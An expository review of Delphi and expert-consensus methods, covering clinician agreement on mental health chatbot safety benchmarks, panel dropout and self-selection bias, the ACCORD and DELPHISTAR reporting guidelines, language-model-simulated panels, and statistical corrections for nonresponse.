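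Clinicians agreed more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), which tested a safety benchmark developed at Spring Health, a mental health company. Six of the company's clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three raters for each conversation. Of the 450 sets of ratings, 336 were unanimous and 113 split two to one, which means pairs of raters agreed 83% of the time, compared with 71–77% for OpenAI. The reference standard used the majority's rating and left out the dissenting one.

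Training and regular feedback probably helped the raters agree, but so did the scoring guide, which broke each aspect into concrete behaviours, such as asking at least one direct question about suicidal thoughts when needed. The guide also already included an answer to the question that divided the psychiatrists. Under it, reminding users of the AI's limits is best practice, and failing to mention that it is an AI is suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. The raters only had to decide whether the chatbot had complied. Their agreement is good evidence that clinicians can apply the rule consistently, but not that they would all have chosen it. The developers did, however, consult outside clinicians and people with experience of suicidal thoughts.

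Automated judges can carry a compromise into much larger tests. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbot responses were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same response correlated at 0.41, while a clinician's and an AI judge's correlated at 0.49. The higher correlation doesn't show that the AI is the better clinician, because a judge can get it by staying close to the clinicians' average. If the clinicians' differences were random, a judge that always matched their shared average would correlate with each of them at √0.41, or about 0.64. If the clinicians fall into strict and lenient camps, a judge in the middle will agree with each camp more than the camps agree with each other, even though its ratings match neither camp's view.

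### Delphi panels on what chatbots should do

Two Delphi studies asked experts directly for rules. *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions* (Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues, 2026) asked which signs of distress a mental health chatbot should watch for and how it should respond. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* (Winiger, Smith and colleagues, 2026) asked hospital chaplains, theologians and researchers what AI should be allowed to do in caring for patients' religious and existential needs. The table compares their panels with the European one.

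| Panel | Invited | First round | Second round | Cutoff for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojanen and colleagues, AI regulation | 203 | 22 | 19 (12 of them returning) | 60% low, 70% medium, 80% high |
| Bolpagni and colleagues, mental health chatbots | 336 | 52 | 39 | 70% |
| Winiger and colleagues, spiritual care | 149 | 102 | 83 | 60% moderate, 80% strong |

The shares of invited experts who completed both rounds were 6%, 12% and 56%. The spiritual care team sent up to five reminders and gave a $50 voucher to each person who finished.

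Bolpagni and colleagues' panel kept 14 areas for monitoring, from suicidal thoughts to behavioural addictions. An area stayed if at least 70% of panellists rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 and the ratings were not too spread out. The team set no such cutoff for how the chatbot should respond. Panellists chose the minimum necessary response from six options, ranging from sympathetic listening to giving emergency contacts, and the most popular option became the recommendation. With 39 panellists, an option could win with as few as eight votes (21%). The abstract still says that experts "mandated" an immediate redirection to human services in the most serious cases. Agreement on those cases may well have been high, but the voting rule did not require it.

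The panel considered manic symptoms serious but dropped them from the list, arguing that a chatbot could not reliably detect them from text. That is a factual claim, which better software or a good test could overturn, but it decided what the rule would cover. OpenAI made mania and psychosis one of its main areas of work in 2025, and the clinicians it consulted endorsed the choice. The study's text lists psychotic symptoms among the excluded areas, but its final table ranks them third, so it is unclear whether the panel excluded them.

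Most of the panel were Italian psychologists, and almost two-thirds had at most five years' experience. Bolpagni and colleagues warn that clinicians may want to protect their own role, and that the members who didn't drop out may have been the most committed. Both could have pushed the panel towards referring users to a person when software might have helped. Bolpagni and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the members who left and those who stayed.

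Winiger and colleagues compared the 19 people who left with the 83 who stayed and found no significant difference on any of the ten items that everyone was asked to rate in the first round. With only 19 leavers, the test could have missed moderate differences, but the small gaps it found were not all in the same direction. The detailed limits on AI appeared only in the second round, so the comparison doesn't cover them, and nobody knows whether ratings of those limits would have been stable.

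Between rounds, answers about what AI can do changed more than answers about what it should do. Agreement that AI might one day take over some spiritual care tasks rose from 54% to 80%, and about half of the panellists who answered in both rounds changed their rating. Agreement that AI needs limits started at 90% and did not change significantly. It had little room to rise, so the difference is only weak evidence that group influence affects norms less than forecasts.

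The panel agreed on limits far more than on the reasons for them. While 87% agreed that AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals, 71% agreed with the objection that such rituals would be invalid or inappropriate, and the answers on that objection were too spread out to count as consensus. Almost everyone (96%) supported a limit on AI's role in moral decisions, but only 41% thought that such decisions should rest with religious authorities. Winiger and colleagues call this "incompletely theorized agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for when people agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

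### Agreed minimum or thin code?

Defenders of consensus can point to the chaplains, who would have set no limits if they had first needed to agree on theology. Developers are under more time pressure, because chatbots will respond to suicidal users whether or not clinicians agree. A cutoff identifies which rules have broad enough support for a company to adopt now, and critics can then hold the company to them. A developer that gave up outside audits would be rejecting a practice that had 98% support on a panel where half the members worked at AI labs.

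Critics reply that a list of agreed items leaves out what people most need guidance on. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) argues that Delphi studies and similar consensus methods lose the conditions that experts attach to their answers. The 2023 survey supports the critics. Its most popular practices were largely ones that the labs had already adopted, and the practices that would have given outsiders influence had the least support. In the spiritual care study, everyone agreed that hospitals should base their use of AI on evidence of safety and effectiveness, but unanimous support for a rule rarely settles an argument, because nobody disputed the rule in the first place.

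Agreed rules also tend not to cover the difficult parts of a conversation. The Italian panel's rule for suicidal thoughts is to provide emergency contacts, but it doesn't cover what to do when the user refuses to call. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested this situation with 150 conversations per chatbot. Because "there is no single correct reply", the researchers did not mark responses as right or wrong. They counted how often a chatbot dropped the referral after a refusal, or offered itself as the user's support in place of other help, and compared these behaviours with principles from clinical guidelines and expert consensus. This method doesn't give developers a pass mark, but it lets clinicians with different philosophies judge the same facts.

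An agreed minimum can still be useful. Clinicians who disagree about disclaimers can still agree that a chatbot must never supply a method of suicide. But the minimum misleads readers who take it as a complete list. A developer who monitored only the Italian panel's 14 areas would miss mania, and could not tell from the list alone whether the experts thought mania was unimportant or thought software could not detect it.

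How organisers handle failed items therefore matters as much as the cutoff. *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, a two-round Delphi study from 2025 with an 80% cutoff, noted the failed items but left them out of its final recommendations. Its organisers had at least asked again about every item, including those that had passed, so chance could remove items as well as add them. Ojanen and colleagues published the spread of answers on contested items alongside the agreed ones, and Jafari and colleagues released the three psychiatrists' ratings. A company that wants its chatbot to remind users that it is an AI can see from those ratings that one psychiatrist insists on the reminder, while another thinks it is enough to suggest professional help.

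## What can organisers do to prevent these distortions?

Organisers can act against these distortions at every stage of a study, from the invitations to the published report. Researchers have tested few of the remedies in experiments, so much of the evidence comes from particular panels that used them.

### Choosing whom to invite

Two groups used Delphi panels to write reporting guidelines for consensus studies, and recruited panellists in different ways. One guideline, DELPHISTAR, covers Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. According to *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, its organisers searched two databases for everyone who had published at least five Delphi studies (863 people) and for lead and senior authors on papers about the method (228). Removing 19 duplicates left 1,072 names. Emails reached 934 of them, and 91 completed the first round.

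The organisers invited people from a defined list and counted the invitations, so readers know that 10% responded and can estimate the possible non-response bias. Nobody can do this for the MIT and Queensland panellists who came through networks or a public form, although a defined list wouldn't have reduced the bias itself.

The other guideline, ACCORD, covers all consensus methods in health research. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, describe recruiting through author lists, a newsletter, a conference and personal contacts, aiming to include every inhabited continent. They invited 133 people. Few of those invited from South America, Asia, Africa and Oceania replied, and 81% of the first-round panellists lived in Europe or North America. To get the mix they wanted, the organisers would have had to reserve places for each region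 and keep inviting people until they filled them.

Organisers can also reserve places for people known to oppose the likely majority view. No trial has tested this, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the adversarial collaboration on AI both recruited people who disagreed, and in both the disagreement lasted to the end.

Reserved places don't work well with a single agreement cutoff. On a panel of 40 with a 75% cutoff, a statement needs 30 votes. If the organisers reserve 10 places for opponents, the statement can still pass with everyone else's support. If they reserve 11, it can't pass unless an opponent changes sides. The organisers would then decide the result when they allocate the places, so they need to report each group's votes separately.

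### Keeping people to the end

For the ACCORD panel, Gattrell and colleagues asked people to agree to take part before sending the first questionnaire, as Sinha and colleagues recommend. Of the 133 people invited, 72 agreed, 58 completed the first round and 51 completed the third. Retention was therefore 88%, compared with 62% (56 of 91) for the DELPHISTAR panel, but only 38% of the people invited to join the ACCORD panel finished. Asking for a commitment makes the rounds easier to compare because fewer people leave between them. This is partly because less committed people drop out before the first round, which counts as self-selection instead of attrition.

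Shorter questionnaires probably help, since Gargon and colleagues found lower response rates for longer ones. Organisers usually shorten later rounds by removing items that have already passed. The DELPHISTAR organisers did this, partly to keep people motivated, but it creates a bias because only the failed items are voted on again. It is safer to give each panellist a random half of the items, as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI does with many of its questions. With 200 panellists and 70% agreement, this would raise the typical chance error on an item from about 3.2 points to 4.6, but the random split would not favour either side.

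Reminders take little effort, but there is little evidence on how many to send. The DELPHISTAR organisers sent two or three per round and lost more people than Gattrell and colleagues, who sent one email the day before each deadline as well as automatic reminders from the survey software. However, the two panels differed in prior commitment, which makes the comparison nearly useless. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to the ACCORD checklist, quote a more personal approach, in which one researcher timed reminders according to national holidays and how quickly each panellist had answered before.

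There is better evidence for payment, from AI Impacts' test of a $50 offer, but it is evidence that payment helps get people to join, not that it keeps them from dropping out. Payment also has an advantage over other rewards, because $50 for each completed round is worth the same to a dissenter as to anyone else.

Organisers can easily re-invite people who missed a round. In the trial by Boel and colleagues, this raised the share who answered the last round from 46% to 61%. Yet the organisers of both guideline panels invited only people who had completed the previous round.

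Organisers learn little if they wait until people have left to ask why. Only 12 people used the link AI Impacts provided for explaining a refusal. The team that surveyed British radiologists learned more by asking in the first questionnaire whether people would accept further ones. An organiser could also ask people who are leaving to re-rate two or three contested items, which would take a minute and leave a record of their final view.

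### Naming only those who finish

To discourage dropout, Sinha and colleagues suggest listing in the publication only the people who completed every round, or only those who agreed to the final consensus statement. They cite an earlier paper for the idea but no evidence that it works. The two versions have different effects.

Naming everyone who finishes rewards persistence regardless of opinion. The DELPHISTAR organisers thanked by name the panellists who had answered all three rounds and wished to be acknowledged. But dissenters may care less about being named in a paper whose conclusions they reject. Suppose 140 of 200 panellists agree with an item, and 70% of each side would stay without the reward. If naming raises retention to 90% among those who agree and 75% among dissenters, 126 and 45 remain. Overall retention rises from 70% to 85.5%, but agreement among those remaining also rises,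 from 70% to 74%, although nobody has changed their mind.

The reward of being named could also reduce bias. If 85% of panellists who agree and 55% of those who dissent would stay without it, agreement would end at 78%. If naming raises those rates to 90% and 80%, agreement would end at 72%. Nobody has run the experiment that would show which case is more common, and a high retention rate alone doesn't show which one occurred.

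Naming only those who accept the final statement is worse, because dissenters then have to sign it to get credit. If 150 people finish and 114 (76%) accept the statement, the paper lists those 114 as contributors and omits the 36 who refused.

Under a fairer rule, organisers would offer to name everyone who answered the first round, note how many rounds each person completed, and state that being named does not imply agreement. Panellists would need to consent, and on a small panel a list of names can make it easier to guess who wrote which comment. Organisers should publish whatever rule they use. ACCORD includes an item on incentives, so authors who follow it have to describe any they used. Authorship, which many of Saeri and colleagues' panellists received, would count as an incentive.

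### Stopping when answers settle

Some organisers keep holding votes until the panel agrees. Logullo and colleagues reproduce the plan of one study whose organisers would revise any statement with less than 66% agreement and survey the panel again, "until consensus was reached for every statement". Such a process can only end in full consensus, unless the organisers give up. Even without revision, a statement with a one-in-five chance of passing each vote has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five votes.

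Organisers can instead stop when answers are stable. In another study that Logullo and colleagues quote, panellists rated measures of care quality on a scale from 1 to 9, which the organisers divided into thirds (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9). They counted a change between rounds as meaningful if an item's median moved to a different third and more than 15% of participants changed thirds. They would stop once at least 75% of the items showed no meaningful change. Under a rule like this, organisers can publish a lasting disagreement as a finding.

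This rule is loose because, as worded, an item must meet both conditions to count as changed. Agreement on an item could rise from 60% to 80%, crossing a 75% cutoff, and the organisers would still record it as stable. More than half the panel rated it 7 or higher both times, so its median never left the top third. A stricter rule would count an item as changed if it met either condition.

Answers can also be perfectly stable while dropout raises the published agreement. This happens if dissenters leave and everyone else repeats their answers. Organisers therefore need to calculate stability for the same people in both rounds and report dropout separately. Fatigue can produce stability too, because tired people repeat themselves, especially when the questionnaire already contains their last answer.

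Organisers can have panels vote again on items that have already reached the agreement threshold, as ACCORD did. Gattrell and colleagues required 80% agreement in at least two rounds. Four items reached 80% in the first round but fell below it in the second. One, on reporting how patients and the public took part, went from 87.5% to 73.1% and then to 76.0%. If the organisers had stopped voting on items once they reached the threshold, this one would have entered the checklist as a strong consensus. It entered anyway because the 11-member steering committee voted unanimously to restore it, but the paper discloses both that decision and the panel's votes.

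In the DELPHISTAR study, by contrast, 21 of the 38 accepted items passed in the first round and the panel never voted on them again. Some passed with exactly the 75% agreement required, including the item on how organisers handle missing expertise and perspectives, which had 66 votes. Fourteen of the 38 items have published agreement below 80%, so they would have missed ACCORD's threshold at that vote.

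Organisers can register these rules before the first round. Under ACCORD, authors have to state where they registered the study, or that they did not register it, and explain any departure from the plan.

### ACCORD and DELPHISTAR compared

The ACCORD and DELPHISTAR guidelines are checklists of what to report, with 35 and 38 items respectively. They don't cover how to run a panel. The table shows what each one includes on the points that matter most for judging a consensus.

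| Point | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each round | Panellists, response rate and their backgrounds | Experts invited and taking part |
| Handling of dropout | No separate item, but response rates are an example of a limitation to discuss | The panel rejected an item on this |
| Consensus threshold | Definition and the reason for choosing it | Definition and how it was measured |
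| Further votes on agreed items | Authors state whether there were any | No separate item |
| When to stop | Covered in the guide to the checklist | Criterion and the reason for it |
| Dissent | The guide covers whether it could block consensus | How organisers handled it |
| Results | Final outcome | Every round and the final outcome |

The rejected DELPHISTAR item covered how organisers deal with refusals and dropouts, including the number of reminders and any analysis of non-response. In the last round, 41 of 56 panellists (73%) rated it important enough to include, one fewer than it needed. An item on showing the Delphi process in a flow chart passed with 42. By that round, 35 of the original 91 panellists had left. The organisers found that the panel's mix of regions and disciplines was similar in each round, but the paper doesn't compare the ratings of those who left with the ratings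 of those who stayed. Dropout could therefore have raised or lowered support for the item, and could have decided whether it was included.

Neither checklist requires authors to compare the answers of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed, and neither has an item on publishing how many people chose each answer. Sinha and colleagues had recommended something close to this in 2011, which was to report a measure of the group's response to every item in every round, preferably with its spread. The DELPHISTAR panel also rejected an item on data availability (61%), although its organisers published their own data.

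They also published reasons from both sides of some disputes. Only 52% of the panel wanted authors to state whether a study was qualitative, quantitative or mixed. The comments show that some panellists considered Delphi quantitative and others qualitative, which the percentage alone would not show.

DELPHISTAR fits a panel on AI policy better than ACCORD because it covers the social sciences as well as health, whereas ACCORD was not intended for fields outside health.

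### Do authors follow them?

Before either guideline existed, van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues (2022), in *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology*, reviewed 18 publications on how well researchers report consensus studies. The reporting gaps they list include stopping criteria, response rates in each round and the criteria for dropping items.

Urbanelli, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, measured some of these gaps in 86 consensus studies on ear, nose and throat medicine. Of these, 54 gave the number of experts in each round, 39 gave results for each round, 22 explained how the organisers had handled dissent, and only 16 had criteria for stopping. They rated three studies "good" and 39 "poor" or "very poor" against DELPHISTAR's items. They searched for studies three weeks after DELPHISTAR came out, so the results are a baseline for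 later comparison and can't show whether authors ignore the guideline.

The evidence on uptake comes from ACCORD's own developers. In *Challenges in Achieving Uptake and Journal Endorsement*, Winchester, Rolfe and colleagues counted 105 citations of ACCORD in its first year, 71 of them in consensus studies. That is few for a field that was already publishing about 1,000 Delphi articles a year in the 2010s, though papers take time to appear. Three journals required authors to use ACCORD and three more encouraged it. Winchester and colleagues did not check whether the studies citing ACCORD reported everything on its list.

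The DELPHISTAR organisers say that an earlier guideline, CREDES, published in 2017 for palliative care, did not fundamentally improve reporting. They suggest its narrow field may be why, and they expect the effect of their own guideline to depend on whether journals require and check its use.

### Delphi without rounds

Organisers can also run a real-time Delphi, which has no rounds, so participants can't drop out between them. Each participant rates an item, immediately sees how others have rated it, and can change the rating then or later.

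Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, randomly assigned 222 parents, health professionals and researchers to a real-time Delphi survey or an ordinary three-round one. The surveys were about neonatal encephalopathy, a brain disorder in newborn babies, and both groups rated the same outcomes that trials could measure. In the real-time group, 83% completed the survey, compared with 54% in the three-round group.

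But the two groups had to do different things to count as having "completed" the study. Real-time participants had to rate the outcomes and reconsider them after seeing the feedback, which the design allowed in one sitting. Three-round participants had to answer three separate questionnaires. Of the three-round group, 85% completed the first one, so the real-time survey kept about as many people as a single questionnaire did. The real-time design prevents attrition by removing the later rounds in which people could drop out. It also gives the organisers a rating from each person before that person has seen anyone else's.

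The two surveys classified 67 of 92 outcomes the same way. The real-time group reached consensus to include 65 outcomes, and the three-round group 50. Of the 19 outcomes that reached this consensus in only one survey, 17 did so in the real-time one. Stronger pressure to conform probably doesn't explain the gap, because real-time participants left most of their ratings unchanged and moved toward the group about 0.05 points less, on a nine-point scale, than three-round participants did. Their ratings were already closer together at the start (a standard deviation of 1.92, against 2.17), so some of the gap may have come from chance differences between the groups, or from which participants stayed.

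Real-time feedback adds another distortion, because people who answer late see more answers than people who answer early. Quirke and colleagues had 17 people answer first so that later participants would have answers to look at. When participants changed a rating, the earliest recruit moved an estimated 78% of the way to the group's final average, and the last recruit moved all the way. The effect was small in this study because few ratings changed. If the first people to reply to an AI survey are the most worried, their answers could pull later answers the same way. The design also lacks a fixed second round in which organisers could check that answers are stable.

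### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that needs no consensus. Organisers ask each expert to estimate the quantities of interest and about ten "seed" quantities from the same field, whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

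Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values below the low figure, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the high figure, and 5% above that. Cooke's calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit this pattern. If *p*ᵢ are the four expected shares, *s*ᵢ the observed ones and *N* the number of seed questions, the test statistic is

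2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the ten true values fall into an expert's four ranges, the expert scores about 0.83. An overconfident expert, with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, scores about 0.002.

The organisers multiply each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and use the product as the expert's weight. The overconfident expert gets less than 1% of the total weight, even with an information score twice the other's. Organisers can also give zero weight to experts below a minimum calibration score.

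Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method on 33 studies, using some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the result. Weighting by performance beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration and information. The gain came from narrower ranges, since the plain average did better on calibration alone.

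Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers can be checked, removes the consensus threshold. If experts answer separately and only once, it also removes the pressure to conform and the dropout between rounds. It does not correct for who agreed to take part, and it can give nearly all the weight to one or two people, so a single recruitment decision may determine the result. The method works only if skill on the seed questions carries over to the real ones. The evidence is discouraging for long-range AI risk, since short-run accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had almost no correlation with participants' estimates for 2100. Norms have no seed questions, because nobody can look up what a chatbot ought to do. Organisers who want to avoid forcing consensus on a norm can run a policy Delphi instead.

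### Panels simulated by language models

Some researchers have replaced part or all of a panel with a language model, which avoids fatigue and dropout among the members it replaces. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) combines Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with panels of about six senior experts and tests the design on advice about exercise training. Gemini reproduced 95% of the conclusions of published expert consensus studies and matched the direction of senior experts' answers 95% of the time, but it lacked their practical experience.

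The second comparison is the better evidence, because a model may have been trained on the published conclusions. High agreement is also easiest to achieve on questions that experts have already settled in print. Agreement on those questions doesn't show that a model could predict how experts would split on new ones, where a panel is most useful.

In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) used language models instead of human experts. Such a study has no dropout or declined invitations, but they list the models' limited knowledge of recent events, biases and sensitivity to starting conditions as weaknesses.

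Simulated panellists also tend to share errors. If *n* panellists make errors of equal size and any two of them have errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is only as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent panellists. With a correlation of 0.1, 200 panellists are worth about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for one model answering under 200 different job descriptions, they are worth two. Human experts who nominate one another have the same problem, but organisers can recruit from elsewhere. Asking the model to play a sceptic produces a sceptical answer without showing how many experts hold that view, so the share who agree depends on how many sceptics the organisers chose to simulate.

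Simulating a panel with a language model doesn't remove self-selection either. The model learned from what people wrote, so it misses experts who never publish their opinions, much as a survey misses those who never answer it. Organisers could still use a simulated panel before a real one to find ambiguous questions or draft the strongest case for a minority view. If they count its answers as votes, measured agreement can rise even though no experts have been added.

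## What can be corrected after the answers are in?

Analysts can correct a published percentage after a panel has finished, but nearly every correction relies on an assumption about the missing answers. In the hypothetical panel on AI, 140 of 200 panellists (70%) agreed with an item in the first round. By the last round, 48 had left, of whom 21 had agreed and 27 had not. Of the 33 dissenters who stayed, 11 had switched to agreeing. The organisers therefore counted 130 agreements among 152 completers, or 85.5%, which was above their 75% cutoff.

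### Worst-case bounds

One method gives a range for agreement without assuming what the 48 leavers thought. Agreement in the last round would have been 65% (130 of 200) if all 48 had opposed the item and 89% (178 of 200) if all had supported it. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed how to work out such bounds for surveys and pointed out that, special cases aside, any single figure for the whole group rests on untestable assumptions.

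The bounds treat the completers' answers as fixed. But if the 27 dissenters had stayed, the feedback would have shown a smaller majority, and fewer than 11 people might have switched.

If a share *r* of the panel finishes and a share *s* of the finishers agree, agreement across the full panel could range from *rs*, if every dropout would have disagreed, to *rs* + (1 − *r*), if every dropout would have agreed. The width of this range equals the dropout rate. *The COMET Handbook* describes a panel on oesophageal cancer surgery that lost 15% of its professionals and 17% of its patients between the first two rounds. Even these fairly modest losses would leave ranges 15 and 17 percentage points wide.

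For the lower end of an item's range to reach a 75% cutoff, at least 75%/*r* of the finishers must support the item, where *r* is the share of the panel that finishes. That is about 83% if 90% of the panel finish, 94% if 80% do, and 99% at the example's retention rate of 76%. If fewer than 75% finish, even a unanimous vote is not enough.

In *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, a Delphi study on treating tic disorders in children, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the lower bound as a routine check. Their main analysis counts only panellists who complete all three rounds. They then recalculate agreement with every valid answer, and again with every missing answer counted as non-agreement. They flag any item whose status changes for discussion at a meeting. However, they let a round go ahead once 70% of the panel respond, and at that response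 rate every item would fail the last calculation, so the flag would no longer separate strong items from weak ones.

The same arithmetic shows how many leavers would have had to agree for an item to pass. In the example, the 75% cutoff requires 150 votes out of 200 and 130 completers agreed, so at least 20 of the 48 leavers (42%) would have had to agree. In the first round, 21 of them did, so the item would have passed by only one vote if the leavers had kept their first answers.

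### Using the leavers' first answers

Organisers who kept each panellist's first answer can narrow the range. Inverse-retention weighting gives each completer extra weight to make up for the leavers who started with the same answer. Of those who first agreed, 85% stayed, so each one who stayed counts as 1/0.85, or about 1.18 people. Only 55% of the first-round dissenters stayed, so each of those counts as 1/0.55, or about 1.82. The 119 completers who agreed throughout count as 140, and the 11 who switched from dissent to agreement count as 20. Weighted agreement is therefore 160 out of 200, or 80%.

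This method assumes that leavers would have moved as stayers with the same first answer did. A third of the dissenters who stayed switched, so weighting assumes that nine of the 27 who left would have switched too. If *x* is the share of leaving dissenters who would have switched, and everyone who had agreed kept agreeing, then

final share = (151 + 27*x*) / 200

This gives 75.5% agreement if none of the dissenters who left would have switched, 80% if a third would have, and 84.5% if two-thirds would have. The true share is probably nearer 75.5% if people left because they felt outnumbered, as Sinha and colleagues suspected some do, and nearer 80% if they left because they were busy. If two of the 21 leavers who had agreed would have changed their minds and none of the leaving dissenters would have, the share falls to 74.5% and the item misses the cutoff.

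Grouping people by more detailed first answers makes the assumption easier to believe. Suppose that 30 of the 60 dissenters had rated the item from 4 to 6 and the other 30 from 1 to 3. In the milder group, 24 stayed in the panel and ten of them switched to agreeing. In the firmer group, nine stayed and one switched. Scaling each group back up to 30 makes the ten count as 12.5 and the one as 3.3, so agreement falls from 80% to 78%. But nine people now represent 30, and a single change of mind among them moves the result by 1.7 points.

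Some teams plan to test first whether people who dropped out had scored differently from those who stayed. *Development of a core outcome set for congenital pulmonary airway malformations*, a protocol for a panel on a lung condition present from birth, describes making this comparison for every outcome, after each round and within each group of participants. Such a test can reveal a difference but doesn't correct for it. Weighting takes so little work that organisers can do it whatever the test finds.

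A simpler correction is to carry forward each leaver's last recorded answer. In the example this gives 75.5%, the same as assuming that no leaver would have changed their answer. This method misleads when the whole panel has learned something between rounds. If the organisers reworded an ambiguous statement after the first round, the leavers' answers refer to the old wording.

Carrying answers forward isn't always cautious, either. If 40 of the 119 agreeing panelists who stayed turn against the item after reading a strong objection, and no dissenter switches, carrying answers forward gives 50% agreement. Weighting gives 46.5%, because it assumes that some of the leavers would also have been persuaded. Bao, Wang and colleagues decided not to carry answers forward.

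Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with plausible answers. An analyst estimates from the panelists who stayed how the last answer depends on the first, uses that estimate to draw a random last answer for each panelist who left, and repeats this perhaps 50 times. In the example, each dissenter who left has about a one-in-three chance of switching in each draw. The 50 results again average about 80%, and most fall between about 77% and 83%.

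That range reflects only chance. It does not cover the possibility that leavers differ from stayers who gave the same first answer, because imputation, like weighting, assumes that they don't. The method also fails if the analyst leaves the first answers out of the model, because the leavers would then be assigned answers at the completers' rate of agreement and the corrected figure would be 85.5% again.

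### People who never answered

Analysts have no first answer to work from for people who declined the invitation, and when most people decline, worst-case bounds are too wide to help. Analysts can narrow the bounds by using what they know about non-respondents' backgrounds, using the answers of people who replied late, or asking some of the non-respondents again.

#### Weighting by known traits

If people in industry make up 20% of respondents but 30% of those invited, an analyst can count each of them 1.5 times. This assumes that, within each group, people who answered think like people who did not.

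Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited 112,101 scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own research questions, and 6,749 (6%) took part. To adjust for nonresponse, they estimated each person's probability of responding from their field, publications, citations, career length and earlier work with AI, and weighted respondents by the inverse of that probability. The weighting hardly changed their conclusions about what makes scientists willing to pursue a hypothesis.

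This is weaker support than it seems. The team had already found no systematic difference between respondents and non-respondents on any of those traits, so the weights would all be close to one and couldn't change the result much, whatever the non-respondents think of AI. Also, the conclusions were about relationships, such as senior scientists being less willing to pursue the hypotheses. A survey that attracts enthusiasts can get such a relationship right and still overstate how enthusiastic scientists are on average.

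Weighting also made little difference to the results of a survey of students at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college. According to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 739 of 2,760 students (26.8%) began the questionnaire, and the researchers used college records to weight the answers by students' majors. The main results were similar with weights for gender and year of entry, with weights for race, and with no weights.

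Surveys of AI researchers have collected the data needed to weight answers for non-response. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI, compares respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents, who had been in the field longer (11.1 years on average, against 8.6) and had more citations (4,528 against 2,741). For the 2019 survey of conference authors, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) examines 446 non-respondents and finds that background traits helped predict who answered.

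By a rough calculation, weighting the 2023 Expert Survey by experience would probably change its results on extremely bad outcomes very little. Among researchers with ten or more years in the field, 51.4% gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. If these researchers were a third of respondents but half of everyone invited, weighting would lower the overall share to 56.2%, and the median would stay at 5%.

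One trait more closely tied to opinion is how much a person has thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought a lot about them gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or a similar catastrophe, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Survey results can't be weighted by this trait because no public record shows it for non-respondents.

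#### Comparing early and late respondents

People who answer only after several reminders would have been non-respondents if the organisers had stopped sooner, so some analysts use them as stand-ins for those who never answer. Suppose 1,000 people receive a survey. At first 100 answer, and 42% of them agree with a statement. After reminders another 50 answer, and 36% of them agree. Overall, 40% of respondents agree. If the other 850 people think like the late respondents, 36.6% of all 1,000 agree.

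The evidence for this method is mixed. *The Effect of Low Survey Response Rates on Estimates of Alcohol Consumption* reports a New Zealand survey in which 31.5% of the drinkers who answered late were binge drinkers, compared with 18.7% of those who answered early. The late respondents had similar backgrounds to people who never replied, but people who refused outright resembled the early respondents. *It takes patience and persistence to get negative feedback about patients' experiences* cites several earlier studies in which late respondents reported worse care than early ones.

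Comparing early and late respondents can give different results for different questions. *Assessing nonresponse bias in a 30-year study* reports that, compared with early respondents, American veterans of the Gulf War era who answered late had 1.87 times the odds of smoking daily but about the same odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. *Revisiting the continuum of resistance model in the digital age* found little difference in health between early and late respondents to a large online health survey in Norway. In age and sex, even the people who answered last were more like the earlier respondents than like the non-respondents. A gap between early and late answers is therefore a useful warning, but the absence of a gap is weak evidence about people who never reply.

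The recent survey *Mapping the Evolving AI Preferences and Care Needs in Orthopedic Transitional Care* found no gap in willingness to use AI systems, which was 80.3% among both the 564 early respondents and the 188 late ones. The researchers caution that late respondents are only a proxy for people who did not respond. In a survey of AI experts, a sceptic who deletes the invitation as a waste of time is more like the New Zealand refusers than like someone who answers the third reminder.

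#### Going back to a sample of non-respondents

The most direct check is to ask some of the non-respondents again. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried this after a survey in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Of 549 people invited, 170 (31%) answered, and their median estimate of the year when this would have a 50% chance of having happened was 2040. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, had replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

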